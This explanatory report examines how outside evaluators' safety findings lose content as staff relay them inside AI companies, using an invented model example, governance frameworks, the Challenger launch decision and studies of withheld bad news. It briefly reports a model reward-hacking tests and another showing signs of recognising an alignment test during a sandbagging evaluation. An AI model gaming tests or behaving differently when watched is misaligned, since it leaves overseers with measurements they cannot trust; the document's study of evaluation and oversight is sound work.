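# How the findings of outside evaluators are passed on inside AI companies

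## What is an external finding, and who handles it inside an AI company?

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release, and several of the largest also have outsiders do part of the testing. An external evaluator is a person or body outside the company that tests its models or examines its safety practices. Some are nonprofits or government institutes, and a few are consultancies. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the head of one nonprofit in the field put the number of these organisations at a few dozen worldwide.

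A finding is an evaluator's conclusion, together with its evidence, scope, confidence, caveats and any recommendation. The people who most need it (the executive who decides on a release, the board member who oversees that executive, the regulator, the public) usually hear it from company staff rather than the evaluator, in a briefing, a slide or a paragraph of a longer document. An intermediary is a person or team that receives a finding and passes it on. Fidelity is the degree to which the recipient gets the conclusion, its strength, its caveats and any recommendation as the evaluator stated them, in time to act. Fidelity differs from accuracy, because a company can faithfully pass on a mistaken finding.

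### From informal pilots to formal agreements

In the early cases, the evaluator had almost no formal standing. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that began as part of the Alignment Research Center, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under non-disclosure agreements. It described this work as informal pilots or research collaborations, and rejected the term "audit", which some people had applied to it. METR had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and there was no formal expectation that its results would inform deployment decisions. OpenAI acknowledged in GPT-4's system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards at release, that the testers could not fine-tune the model and never had the final version.

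Under those terms, company staff's interpretation of a finding was final, because the evaluator could not publicly correct a poor summary and no decision-maker had committed to reading the original.

Companies then began to write outside testing into their procedures. The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for judging severe risks, assigned one internal team to coordinate with another on third-party auditing. In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, described the range of practice among its members in *Third-Party Assessments*, which sorts the work by function. In confirmation, an outsider checks the developer's own tests and reasoning, for example by re-running an evaluation whose result fell just short of a danger threshold. In robustness work, the outsider uses its own methods, which may include attacks on the safeguards.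 In supplementation, the outsider provides expertise or capacity that the company lacks, often by designing tests for internal use.

The Forum holds that such assessments complement internal safety processes and do not replace them. This affects how faithfully findings are passed on, though the Forum does not spell out how. A confirmatory finding is a judgement on the developer's own assessment, so the staff best placed to understand it may be those whose work it criticises. A supplementary finding tends to become part of the company's assessment, which may leave no separate document to check the company's version against. Findings from robustness work are the easiest to trace, because the evaluator has its own method and result. The Forum lists protocols for sharing findings among the things the field still has to develop.

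The use of outside evaluators grew quickly in 2026. In August OpenAI said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate the cyber capabilities of its Astra model before deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In September six companies made a non-binding pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. By November OpenAI had signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to embed evaluators in the company, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. However, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted researchers who found their access far narrower than promised.

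Some evaluators now publish full reports on their own websites, which METR could not do with its early work. But the evaluators who spoke to NPR said there is no standard for what a report must include or may leave out.

### The parts of a finding

An invented example will make the terms concrete. Suppose an evaluator tests an unreleased model called Lapwing, to learn whether its safeguards stop a skilled attacker from obtaining attack code for industrial control systems. The finding has six parts:

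- Conclusion: a skilled attacker can get past Lapwing's safeguards and obtain working attack code.
- Evidence: in 18 of 60 attempts the model wrote code that took control of a simulated water-treatment plant.
- Scope: two expert testers worked for ten days, in English, on a near-final version of the model. They did not test the account monitoring that the company plans to switch on at launch.
- Confidence: high that the bypass works, low on how often a less skilled attacker would succeed.
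- Caveats: the success rate was still climbing when time ran out, so 18 in 60 is a lower bound.
- Recommendation: hold back general release until the company has repaired the safeguard and the evaluator has tested it again.

Most of this matches what OpenAI asks outside reports to state in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026): the claim under test, the content of the tasks, the exact system, the time and computing budget, the methods used to draw out the behaviour, and the checks on validity. That list does not include recommendations, but the Frontier Model Forum counts actionable recommendations among the marks of an effective assessment, so the industry's own guidance on them is uneven.

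The playbook also includes real cases in which a result would be misleading without its caveat. METR's first-pass estimate was that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a skilled person roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, meaning that the model had exploited a shortcut in the test. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. When Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose to avoid restrictions, the model answered correctly throughout, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test. "No deliberate underperformance" is a true summary of Apollo's result, but a reader who sees only that summary will trust the result more than the evidence warrants.

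A finding does not have to come from a test. OpenAI distinguishes an evaluation, which is a particular test or measurement, from an assessment, which is a broader judgement that may also draw on documents and interviews. Findings from assessments are harder to pass on without changing their meaning, because there may be no number like 18 in 60 to include in the summary.

### The route through the company

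The Lapwing finding would usually go first to a technical contact, the employee who arranged the evaluator's access. That person shares it with the safety or evaluation team, which compares it with the results of its own tests on the same model. Deployment staff then read it to see whether the launch date needs to change, lawyers to check confidentiality and reporting duties, and policy and communications staff to consider how governments and the press will react. A version of the finding then goes up to an internal safety committee, then to executives, then to the board.

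The senior levels of this route are better documented. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff compile the results of automated tests into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a cross-functional group of company leaders. If a model is capable enough to need special protections, a Safeguards Report sets out how harm could occur, how well the safeguards work and what risk remains. The SAG makes a recommendation, and "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone they designate, makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees that decision.

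An outside finding can enter this process at several points. The SAG can ask for a "deep dive", which may include third-party evaluation, and it can seek independent expert opinion on the evidence. It is also responsible for reviewing "relevant reports and all other relevant materials", which could include an evaluator's full report. But the framework doesn't require the SAG to see the evaluator's own text. A summary of the finding in the Safeguards Report would satisfy the written procedure, even if the summary was poor and nobody noticed.

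OpenAI Leadership ranks above the SAG, appoints its members and chair, and can decide without its participation. The board can reverse a decision, and its committee can demand reports from Leadership. Under OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, company leadership also briefs the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. At a company with this structure, directors would learn of the Lapwing finding from the executives whose decision they are supposed to check, after the finding had passed through the technical contact, the safety team and the SAG. Employees can request a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, and can raise concerns if they think the company has broken its policy.

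Findings can leave the company in two ways: through the system card or through reports to regulators. In the system card, OpenAI allows itself to redact or summarise results to protect intellectual property or safety. For regulators, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, provides for a separate model report on the assessment of severe risks. It also makes the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for oversight on the European side. Findings that describe an actual safety incident are handled separately under an incident response plan, and staff work out whether the law requires the company to report them.

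These arrangements may change, since OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework by August 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A finding can also affect decisions other than release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages.

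Anthropic's process centres on Risk Reports, which periodically describe the dangers its models pose and the company's reasons for going ahead. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, under version 3.0 of the policy, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors) must approve a report if the decision to proceed rests partly on a marginal risk assessment, an estimate of how much risk the company adds to what already exists. An independent third party reviews the report if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic judges the redactions significant. Version 3.2, adopted in April 2026, lets the Trust request external review and approve the choice of reviewers, and entitles it to regular briefings. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since July, has separate sections on redactions and on the contents of external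 reviews.

So at Anthropic a body other than management can start an outside review, which OpenAI's framework does not explicitly provide for. How far this provision can be relied on is open to doubt. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi's commentary on version 3.0, counts the veto points held by the chief executive, the board and the Trust among the policy's "soft" commitments, because Anthropic can change the policy's contents at any time.

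### Never found, badly passed on, or overruled

Suppose the company releases Lapwing and an attacker uses it against a real water plant. Outside testing did not prevent the harm, and there are three quite different explanations.

The evaluator may have missed the problem, since its testers worked only in English and the attacker's method may depend on another language. Short test periods make such misses more likely. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates the biological capabilities of models, agreed with OpenAI on five business days for Astra, reduced the scope of its assessment, and then received four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of independent evaluations, says that they often need at least 20.

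The failure is one of transmission only if the evaluator found the problem but an intermediary passed it on badly, so the executives approved the release without knowing that experts had already broken the safeguard.

The remaining possibility is that the executives received all six parts of the finding and released the model anyway. They may have trusted the account monitoring to catch attackers, or decided the risk didn't justify a delay. OpenAI's framework expressly gives Leadership the power to accept residual risk. Some people may think that decision reckless, but the finding would still have reached the executives who made it.

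Each failure needs a different fix. More time and access help evaluators find problems, and reporting rules help findings reach decision-makers, but neither helps when an executive understands the risk and accepts it. From outside, a finding that was relayed badly looks the same as one that was overruled, because in both cases the company ships a model with a flaw that someone had reported. Telling them apart requires a record of what the decision-makers read. OpenAI has committed to documenting the reports made to the SAG and the group's reasoning, so some of that record should exist inside the company.

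This failure can also overlap with the first. If SecureBio's four days limited what it could find, that is a problem of access, and a summary that reported its results without mentioning the four days would add a problem of transmission.

### Kinds of distortion

Several things can go wrong as a finding is passed on, and more than one can happen to the same finding. The labels below describe what happens to the finding, not anyone's motive.

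| Distortion | What happens to the Lapwing finding |
|---|---|
| Omission: part of the finding drops out | The summary gives the 18 successes in 60 but leaves out that the rate was still climbing. |
| Softening: the finding comes across as less severe or less certain | "Can obtain working attack code" becomes "may obtain some relevant assistance". |
| Reframing: the facts stay, but a new context or emphasis supports a different conclusion | "The safeguards held in 42 of 60 attacks by experts." |
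| Delay: the finding arrives too late to use | The safety committee gets the report two days after the executives approve the release. |
| Wrong recipient: the finding goes to someone who cannot act on it | The report goes to the staff who draft the system card and never reaches the committee. |

Reframing is the hardest of these to object to because the sentence about 42 attacks is entirely true. An executive who reads it will probably conclude that the safeguards mostly work, but the evaluator's point was that a determined attacker can try again.

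Some changes to a finding do not distort it. The public version of the Lapwing finding should leave out the method of the bypass, and it can do so while keeping the conclusion, its strength, the caveats and the recommendation. The safety team can also report the finding accurately and still disagree with it. The team may think that account monitoring would have stopped the attacks, and the committee ought to hear that argument. The committee can weigh it against the finding if the team sends both. If the team sends only its own revised conclusion, that the risk is low because monitoring will catch attackers, the committee will not know that the evaluator reached a different conclusion, or that nobody outside the company had tested the monitoring.

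## How does a finding lose content when nobody intends it?

A finding loses content when a safety team chooses to send the committee only its own revised conclusion. Findings also lose content when nobody is trying to weaken them, because each person who passes on a technical result has to shorten it and put it in terms the next reader will understand.

### What intermediaries are for

Companies could avoid this by sending the evaluator's full report to everyone, but that would often make things worse. An executive who received sixty pages on Lapwing, the invented model whose safeguards the outside testers got past, would need to know whether 18 successes in 60 attempts is a lot, how closely the simulated water plant resembles a real one, and what account monitoring can catch. An intermediary can tell her, and may also notice a mistake in the report, for example that someone had accidentally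 switched off a safety filter before the tests. In the week before a release, the executive may also receive dozens of other results, so somebody has to decide which ones she should read first. The report also explains how to carry out the bypass, and as few people as possible should see those instructions.

The need for translation depends on what people inside the company already know. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) defined the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and apply it, and argued that this ability comes largely from prior related knowledge. When outsiders' expertise differs a lot from that of most employees, a few employees tend to become "gatekeepers" or "boundary spanners", who follow what happens outside and translate it for their colleagues. The paper is about innovation, but a safety finding also has to pass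 from outside experts to employees whose expertise may differ from theirs.

Even with a good gatekeeper, a firm won't absorb outside information unless the people who receive the translation have some background of their own. If the committee doesn't understand why a rising success rate makes 18 in 60 a lower bound, the safety team's understanding won't help much. Cohen and Levinthal also thought that relying on one central gatekeeper works badly when technology is changing quickly and unpredictably, because nobody can tell in advance who in the firm will need a given piece of information. In those conditions, they recommended exposing a wider range of people to outside information. AI development seems to fit those conditions well, which is a reason not to route every finding through one technical contact.

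*External Communication and Project Performance* compared project groups with and without gatekeepers in a single R&D organisation. Gatekeepers linked groups to outside knowledge effectively only when the work was locally oriented, meaning roughly that it depended on the organisation's own concepts and problems. For universally oriented work, direct contact between project members and outsiders was more effective. By analogy, a company's safety researchers should probably talk to the evaluator about the Lapwing bypass themselves, since both sides know the methods. A translator is more useful to executives deciding on a release, because they need to know what the result means for the company's own systems and plans. But this is one study of R&D projects, so it is only suggestive evidence about what happens to safety findings.

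### Passing on the conclusion without the evidence

When a result is translated, the person closest to the evidence usually draws a conclusion and passes it on without the material others would need to check it. *Organizations*, a classic of organisation theory from 1958, calls this "uncertainty absorption" (March and Simon, 1993). People further along can decide whether to trust the person who drew the conclusion, but they can't easily reason their way to a different one.

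Large organisations couldn't function unless intermediaries passed on conclusions instead of all the evidence, because executives don't have time to work through the evidence for every result. This causes problems when the intermediary's conclusion is poorly supported, or when the recipient needs the answer to a different question. For example, a safety team may have asked only whether the Lapwing bypass works, while the executive wants to know whether account monitoring would make it safe to launch despite the bypass.

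Suppose the Lapwing finding goes through four relays, and everyone involved is honest, competent and busy:

| Relay | What the recipient reads | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Technical contact to safety team | "Testers got past the safeguards and obtained working attack code for industrial control systems in 18 of 60 attempts. High confidence for experts, low for less skilled attackers. The rate was still climbing. They want general release held until we repair this and they retest." | Scope: two testers, ten days, English only, a near-final version, account monitoring not tested |
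| Safety team to safety committee | "External test: working attack code in 18 of 60 attempts. High confidence for experts, low for others. Evaluator advises holding release until repair and retest." | Caveat: the rate was still climbing |
| Safety committee to executives | "External testers got past the safeguards in 18 of 60 attempts. We recommend release with account monitoring on while the team makes repairs." | Recommendation and confidence |
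| Executives to board | "External testing found a weakness in the safeguards. Monitoring will be on at launch and a repair is under way." | Evidence, and most of the conclusion |

Each omission has an ordinary explanation. The technical contact arranged the tests, so she already knows their scope and doesn't think it worth writing down. The safety team enters the result beside its own in a table that has a column for success rates but none for trends. An AI-written summary can drop a caveat just as easily. The committee's job is to make a recommendation, so it sends its own and leaves out the evaluator's. The executives have ten minutes with the board, so they keep their account short. The directors read nothing false, but they don't learn that the testers obtained working attack code or that the evaluator wanted to hold the release.

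The first omission may do the most damage, because the omitted details include the fact that the evaluator never tested account monitoring. That was a background detail when the technical contact wrote her message, but it became important two relays later, when the committee proposed monitoring as the reason to go ahead. An intermediary can't always know which details a later decision will depend on, so even a careful summary may leave out one of them.

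### How much survives several relays

The economists Gordon Tullock and Anthony Downs, who each wrote a book on bureaucracy in the 1960s, argued that losses accumulate as information moves through a hierarchy. Both expected officials to slant what they passed on in their own interest, but honest mistakes accumulate in the same way.

The simple model behind their accounts assumes that every relay loses the same share of the content, *d*, so (1 − *d*)ⁿ of a finding survives *n* relays. If each of four relays loses 10%, about 66% of the finding gets through. If each loses 20%, about 41% does. To deliver 90% of a finding after four relays, each intermediary could lose only about 2.6%, which is hard for anyone whose job is to summarise. Using fewer intermediaries helps about as much as using more careful ones. Starting from four relays that each lose 20%, halving the number of relays raises the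 share delivered to 64%, and halving the loss at each raises it to about 66%.

These percentages are not estimates for any real company, partly because some parts of a finding matter more than others. The remark that the success rate was still climbing takes up very little of the Lapwing report, but without it a reader will mistake a minimum for a measured rate. People also tend to pass on headline conclusions, because those are what others ask for, and to leave out qualifications, because the headline makes sense without them. A summary could therefore mislead even if it kept 90% of the words.

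The model also depends on intermediaries losing things independently of one another. Staff at the same company share templates, training and ideas about what matters, so they're likely to drop the same things. If all four would drop the same 20%, then 80% of the finding survives rather than 41%, because the first would already have removed everything the others would drop. But if summaries from two teams both lacked the same caveat, a reader who compared them would become more confident in a misleading result. The formula also leaves out the later mistakes that early losses can cause, as with the untested account monitoring.

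Some relays restore content. A committee member might ask for the original report, or someone on the safety team might phone the evaluator to ask what happened in the last ten attempts. The formula doesn't account for this, because under it the share of content that survives can never rise.

Downs proposed several remedies. Leaders can bypass layers of management and speak to the people closest to the facts. They can arrange to receive the same information by more than one route. They can also correct for known bias, for instance by reading "moderate risk" as "serious risk" when it comes from a team that habitually understates risk.

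For outside findings, bypassing is probably the most promising of these, because the evaluator is outside the company's hierarchy and could present a result to the committee in person. But leaders can't do this for every result, so they still depend on somebody to tell them which ones to hear in person. Overlapping channels help only if they lose different information. Discounting can correct an understated severity, but it can't recover a missing fact. For example, an executive who distrusts a summary still can't infer from it that the testers worked only in English.

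### The Challenger launch decision

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters, where rubber seals called O-rings should have contained it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the accident "the most well-recorded disaster ever", according to Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, and the record shows in unusual detail how a technical warning failed to reach the people in charge. The warning came from engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the boosters. Thiokol had a commercial stake in the programme, so it isn't a close match for an independent evaluator, but its engineers' advice had to pass through several layers of management, much as an evaluator's findings do.

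NASA's launch reviews moved up through four levels. Contractors at Level IV reported to project managers at Level III. The project managers for the boosters worked at the Marshall Space Flight Center. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, was at Level II, and Jesse Moore, the associate administrator for space flight, was at Level I.

On the afternoon before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature would be about 26°F at the planned launch time. The coldest O-rings on any previous flight had been at 53°F. The engineers feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joint in time. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later took testimony on what happened to this concern over the following hours.

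The first teleconference, at 5:45 pm, left two Marshall managers with different impressions. Judson Lovingood thought Thiokol was recommending a delay, and he suggested bringing Marshall's director into the next call and alerting Aldrich. Stanley Reinartz, who managed the shuttle projects office, heard only questions that the right people should look into. Reinartz told the Commission that he himself decided not to take the matter to Level II.

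On a second call that evening, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. The evidence for this limit was thin. The worst leakage past a seal had occurred on the 53°F flight, but a flight at 75°F had also shown some. When asked to quantify his concern, the engineer Roger Boisjoly said he couldn't. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, argued that the data didn't change the existing case for flying. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch over the contractor's objections.

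Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch. A senior vice president, Jerald Mason, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers made the final decision without the engineers. At about 11 pm Thiokol told NASA that temperature effects were a concern but the data were inconclusive, and recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke up.

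Lund later told the Commission that the usual roles had switched without his noticing. Contractors normally had to show that they were ready to fly, but that night Thiokol had tried to prove the booster would fail, and it couldn't. The engineers' finding was essentially that nobody knew how the seals would behave in such cold. Findings like this are easy to lose, because a listener who expects proof of danger can hear "we don't know" as "there is no problem". If an AI evaluator reports that the testing time was too short to rule out a dangerous capability, listeners may misread that finding in the same way.

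Even less reached the people above. At around 11:30 pm Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Aldrich and warned him that the ships waiting to recover the boosters were in heavy seas and that NASA might lose some parachutes, but they didn't mention the O-rings. At about 5 am they told Marshall's director, William Lucas, about the previous night's discussion. By Lucas's account, he learned that some people at Thiokol had been worried about the cold, but that Thiokol and Marshall had discussed it thoroughly and now agreed there was no problem. He passed nothing on, since he wasn't in the launch decision chain. Aldrich, Moore, the launch director and the head of the Kennedy Space Center all told the Commission that they hadn't known of Thiokol's objections. This is a very clear case of uncertainty absorption, because Lucas heard about the agreement without most of the argument behind it, and the officials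 who could have stopped the launch heard about neither.

The same thing had been happening more slowly for over a year. When Aldrich went back through the flight readiness reviews, he found one that gave figures for O-ring erosion. A review in early 1985 mentioned the problem again but referred back to the old figures. Later reviews recorded only that there had been another instance and it was not of concern.

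NASA also had overlapping channels of the kind Downs recommended. Flight anomalies were supposed to go up to Level II in separate reports, but Marshall's booster project didn't classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it sent no reports about it. A task force of Thiokol and Marshall engineers was testing the seals, but it didn't report to Level II. The readiness reviews and the anomaly reports both failed because they relied on the same project's view that the erosion was acceptable.

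### An ambiguous warning about ice

A second warning, on the morning of the launch, is a clearer example of unintended loss. Rockwell, which built the shuttle orbiter, worried that ice on the launch pad might break loose and damage the vehicle. Rocco Petrone, the head of its shuttle division, phoned his managers in Florida and told them to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought it was not safe to launch.

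One of them, Robert Glaysher, testified that he first told NASA that Rockwell could not "100 percent assure" that it was safe to fly, then quickly changed this to say that Rockwell could not assure it. Aldrich remembered hearing that Rockwell wouldn't give an unqualified go because the ice posed a small additional risk that nobody could quantify. NASA's director of shuttle engineering said it hadn't sounded like one of Rockwell's normal objections. Petrone's "not safe" had become a small additional risk by the time Aldrich weighed it, and there's no sign that anyone meant to weaken it.

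The Commission found Rockwell's recommendation about the ice ambiguous and doubted that NASA's senior managers had given the concern proper weight, though it concluded that the ice did not cause the accident. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reported a complaint that many people in the launch process had in effect voted "maybe". The proposed remedy was to make people take a stand and to record it. Rockwell would then have had to say clearly "go" or "no go".

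### Structural secrecy or suppression?

The O-ring warning is harder to classify. On one reading, managers knew that the launch was dangerous and kept the warning from their superiors. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission's view was that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and failed to inform senior officials. The Commission also wrote that NASA had minimised the growing problems with the joint in management briefings and reports. It criticised a tendency at Marshall to contain serious problems instead of passing them up, and concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position to accommodate a major customer.

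After a ten-year study, Vaughan (1996) concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* that damage to the O-rings had gradually come to seem normal at NASA. She rejected the claim that managers had knowingly overruled their engineers. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that engineers kept making repairs and the shuttle kept coming back, so NASA accepted the damage as a tolerable risk. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. A second part of her explanation is "structural secrecy", which *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) describes as a lack of communication within the layers of NASA's administration. Knowledge of the joint that the O-rings sealed was scattered among groups that each saw part of the problem, so senior officials could fail to learn of it without anyone trying to deceive them.

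The two readings share most of the same events and differ mainly over what the managers believed. Some of the Commission's own evidence on that point supports Vaughan. The Commission found that, in the readiness reviews, neither Thiokol's management nor Marshall's project managers seemed to think the erosion risk was critical. Mulloy testified that he hadn't told Aldrich about the argument with Thiokol because it was a Level III issue that had been resolved. If he believed that, he was omitting a question he thought was closed, not hiding a danger.

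But structure doesn't fully explain the omission. Reinartz decided not to inform Level II after a colleague had suggested doing so and before Thiokol had changed its mind. He and Mulloy then spoke to Aldrich by phone and discussed parachutes, but not the warning. Their testimony is also weaker evidence than it looks, because after a fatal accident they had strong reason to present the omission as an honest judgement. The same caution applies to senior officials such as Lucas, who testified that he would have objected if he had known how strongly the engineers opposed the launch. It seems likely that the managers consciously left the warning out and sincerely thought it didn't matter.

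Aldrich testified that NASA's programme requirements already obliged project managers to bring critical problems to him at Level II, and through him to Level I. But the project managers decided which problems were critical, so a problem they misjudged could go unreported despite the rule. OpenAI's framework has a similar gap. It has the Safety Advisory Group review relevant reports, but somebody first has to decide whether an evaluator's report is relevant.

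## Why would staff soften or reframe a finding?

The employee who decides whether an evaluator's report is relevant usually has other work that the report could disrupt. She may have promised a launch date or helped build the safeguard that the testers got past. Even if she has nothing at stake, she may dislike telling a senior colleague that his release is unsafe.

### What each team stands to lose

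Every team that handles the Lapwing finding has some reason, arising from its responsibilities, to prefer a milder version. Many employees will set those reasons aside.

Deployment staff have a launch date to meet. Customers may have signed contracts that depend on it, and a competitor may release first. These are legitimate reasons to avoid delay, and executives should weigh them. But deployment staff can also make the finding look easier to deal with than it is, for example by changing "repair this before release" to "we will repair this in the first update". They can also ask for another round of checks, which is sensible if the result is doubtful but otherwise may hold up the finding until after the launch.

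Lawyers think about how a document would look in court. If someone used Lapwing to attack a water plant, a memo calling the model dangerous would be evidence that the company knew. Lawyers are right to stop colleagues from writing "catastrophic" about a result that doesn't support the word. But the same caution can lead them to replace "working attack code" with "potential concerns", or to move a discussion from email to a phone call, where nobody keeps a record of the caveats. They may even advise an executive to avoid direct knowledge of a problem. Patricia Miller, a consultant who studied pressure on internal auditors (employees who check a company's own controls), described a chief executive who followed such advice from his lawyers and refused to meet the head of audit.

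Communications staff worry about reputation, and policy staff worry about how governments will react. A journalist could easily read the 18 successes in 60 attempts as the chance that any user can sabotage a water plant, so it's reasonable to explain that the testers were experts. Staff can easily go on from there to stress the 42 attempts that failed. That emphasis does the most harm inside the company if staff finish the public wording first and busy colleagues copy it into their own briefings.

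The people who protect the company's trade secrets will also want to remove details of how the safeguard works, often with good reason. But the same details may explain why the safeguard failed, and a reader who sees a gap in the text can't tell whether staff removed something to protect a trade secret or to avoid embarrassment.

Safety staff probably have the most complicated motive, because they want executives to keep listening to them. If they raise an alarm over Lapwing and the problem turns out to be minor, executives may discount the next warning. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* gives some support for this worry. In one experiment, 60 students read a negative report and information about its writer, and the writer's credibility greatly influenced whether they thought the report relevant. So a safety team has good reason to check a finding before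 passing it on. But a team that raises only what it is sure of will hold back uncertain findings, such as that the testers ran out of time before they could rule out a dangerous capability. It may also be slow to pass on an outside result that shows its own tests missed something.

Most of these concerns should be considered in the decision. An executive would want to know that a delay breaks a contract or that a memo creates legal risk. A team distorts the finding when it settles the trade-off itself by changing what it reports.

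### The reluctance to give bad news

People often hold back bad news even when it has nothing to do with them. Psychologists call this the MUM effect, for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes one of the first tests of it, which Rosen and Tesser ran in 1970. Each of 36 subjects was working on a dummy task when an experimenter came in and announced that another participant, who was out of the room, should phone home for some good or bad news. That participant, who was secretly working with the experimenters, then arrived. All but one of the subjects mentioned that there was a message. When the news was good, 82% also said that it was good, but only 26% said so when it was bad, even after the other person asked whether they knew anything else about the call.

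In a 1972 follow-up, subjects took a message for one of two people in a waiting room. If the intended recipient came back first, all the subjects passed on good news but only half passed on bad news. If the other person came back first, 85% told them about the call and whether the news was good or bad. Subjects were reluctant to share bad news only with the person it would hurt. If staff at AI companies behave similarly, the Lapwing result could become common knowledge among engineers while the executive who championed the release hears little about it.

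Later experiments found subtler effects. In *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, Dibble (2008) ran a study with 165 people in which one person told a friend or a stranger their score on a fake test. The messengers waited longer before giving low scores, and they questioned the test's validity only when the score was low. The second result seems especially relevant to AI evaluations, which always have some methodological weakness. A safety team that criticises an evaluator's methods may be right, but it should worry if it does so only after bad results.

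Researchers disagree about why people hesitate to pass on bad news. Dibble reports that most earlier studies pointed to fear of the recipient's disapproval. The results of *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, an experiment with 309 people, fit better with a private fear of distressing the recipient, and the reluctance was about the same face to face, by text and by email. If that is right, letting staff send bad news in writing won't remove their reluctance. Reluctance also depends on how important the news is. In *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers left postcards on public transport in five European cities as if someone had lost them. In every city except Madrid, finders returned more of the cards with good news than with bad news, but only when the message was important.

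These experiments apply only partly to AI companies, because the subjects mostly had no duty to deliver anything, while a safety team is usually responsible for reporting results. In a study closer to office life, Head and colleagues had 35 students play middle managers with instructions to pass on a vice president's budget decisions. The students delivered bad news in person significantly more often than by phone or memo, although the researchers had expected them to use memos to avoid refusing people face to face. An explicit duty may therefore reduce avoidance, but the study measured only how people delivered the news, not whether they would have kept quiet without instructions. Telling someone in person also lets the messenger soften the news by explaining the cause or offering hope of improvement. That is kind to a colleague who has lost a pay rise, but an executive deciding on Lapwing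 may remember mainly the hope.

### Optimistic project reports

Evidence from real workplaces is closer to the case of an AI company. MIT Sloan Management Review summarises a 2007 study in which Snow, Keil and Wallace looked at the records of 56 experienced software project managers. The managers wrote biased status reports 60% of the time, and the bias was more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic, so over 40% of the reports made a project look better than it was.

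These managers were reporting on their own projects, so the figures apply best to staff summarising an outside finding about their own safeguard, and less well to someone with no stake in the result. The projects were also ordinary software, where the harm from a rosy report is usually a late or broken product. The same group of researchers found that people with a stronger sense of personal morality were more willing to report bad news when a defective product might hurt others, so there is some reason to hope that staff would be more candid about a dangerous model.

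Other results are less reassuring. Employees in one study were less likely to report a problem if they felt responsible for it and thought there was still time to fix it, which is roughly the position of the team repairing Lapwing's safeguard. Project managers were also more likely to slant their reports when the executive above them had power over their careers, and less willing to be truthful about a project that a senior manager had repeatedly championed. Anandasivam and Premm, who surveyed 91 people working on government information systems, found more biased reporting on projects that were large, important and weakly controlled. A major model release is large and important, though how tightly a company controls reporting on it will vary.

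Sending in auditors can make staff less open. In a study of state government projects, some teams under scrutiny tried to hide the true status of their work from the auditors. The auditors concluded that the teams were deceptive or incompetent and increased their scrutiny, and the teams became more defensive. Something similar could happen between an AI company's staff and an outside evaluator if each starts to assume the worst about the other.

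MIT Sloan Management Review also describes the case of HealthCare.gov, the American government's health insurance website, which barely worked when it opened in October 2013. An outside consulting firm had reportedly warned of many of the problems in late March, and some senior White House officials had a briefing on its report in April. But some lawmakers said that officials and contractors were still telling Congress in September that the project was on track.

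### Pressure on internal auditors

The surveys of project managers mostly concern people who shade reports of their own accord. Managers also tell some internal auditors to change their findings. Miller and Larry Rittenberg, an emeritus professor of accounting, surveyed about 500 North American heads of internal audit. *Internal Auditors Face Intense Political Pressures to Influence Findings* (Wisconsin School of Business, 2015) reports that nearly 55% said someone had directed them to omit or modify an important finding at least once, and 49% said they had been told not to audit high-risk areas.

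The first figure includes any head of audit who received such an instruction even once in their career. That career may have lasted decades and produced hundreds of reports, so the figure doesn't mean that managers tamper with half of all findings. It also doesn't show how many of the auditors obeyed.

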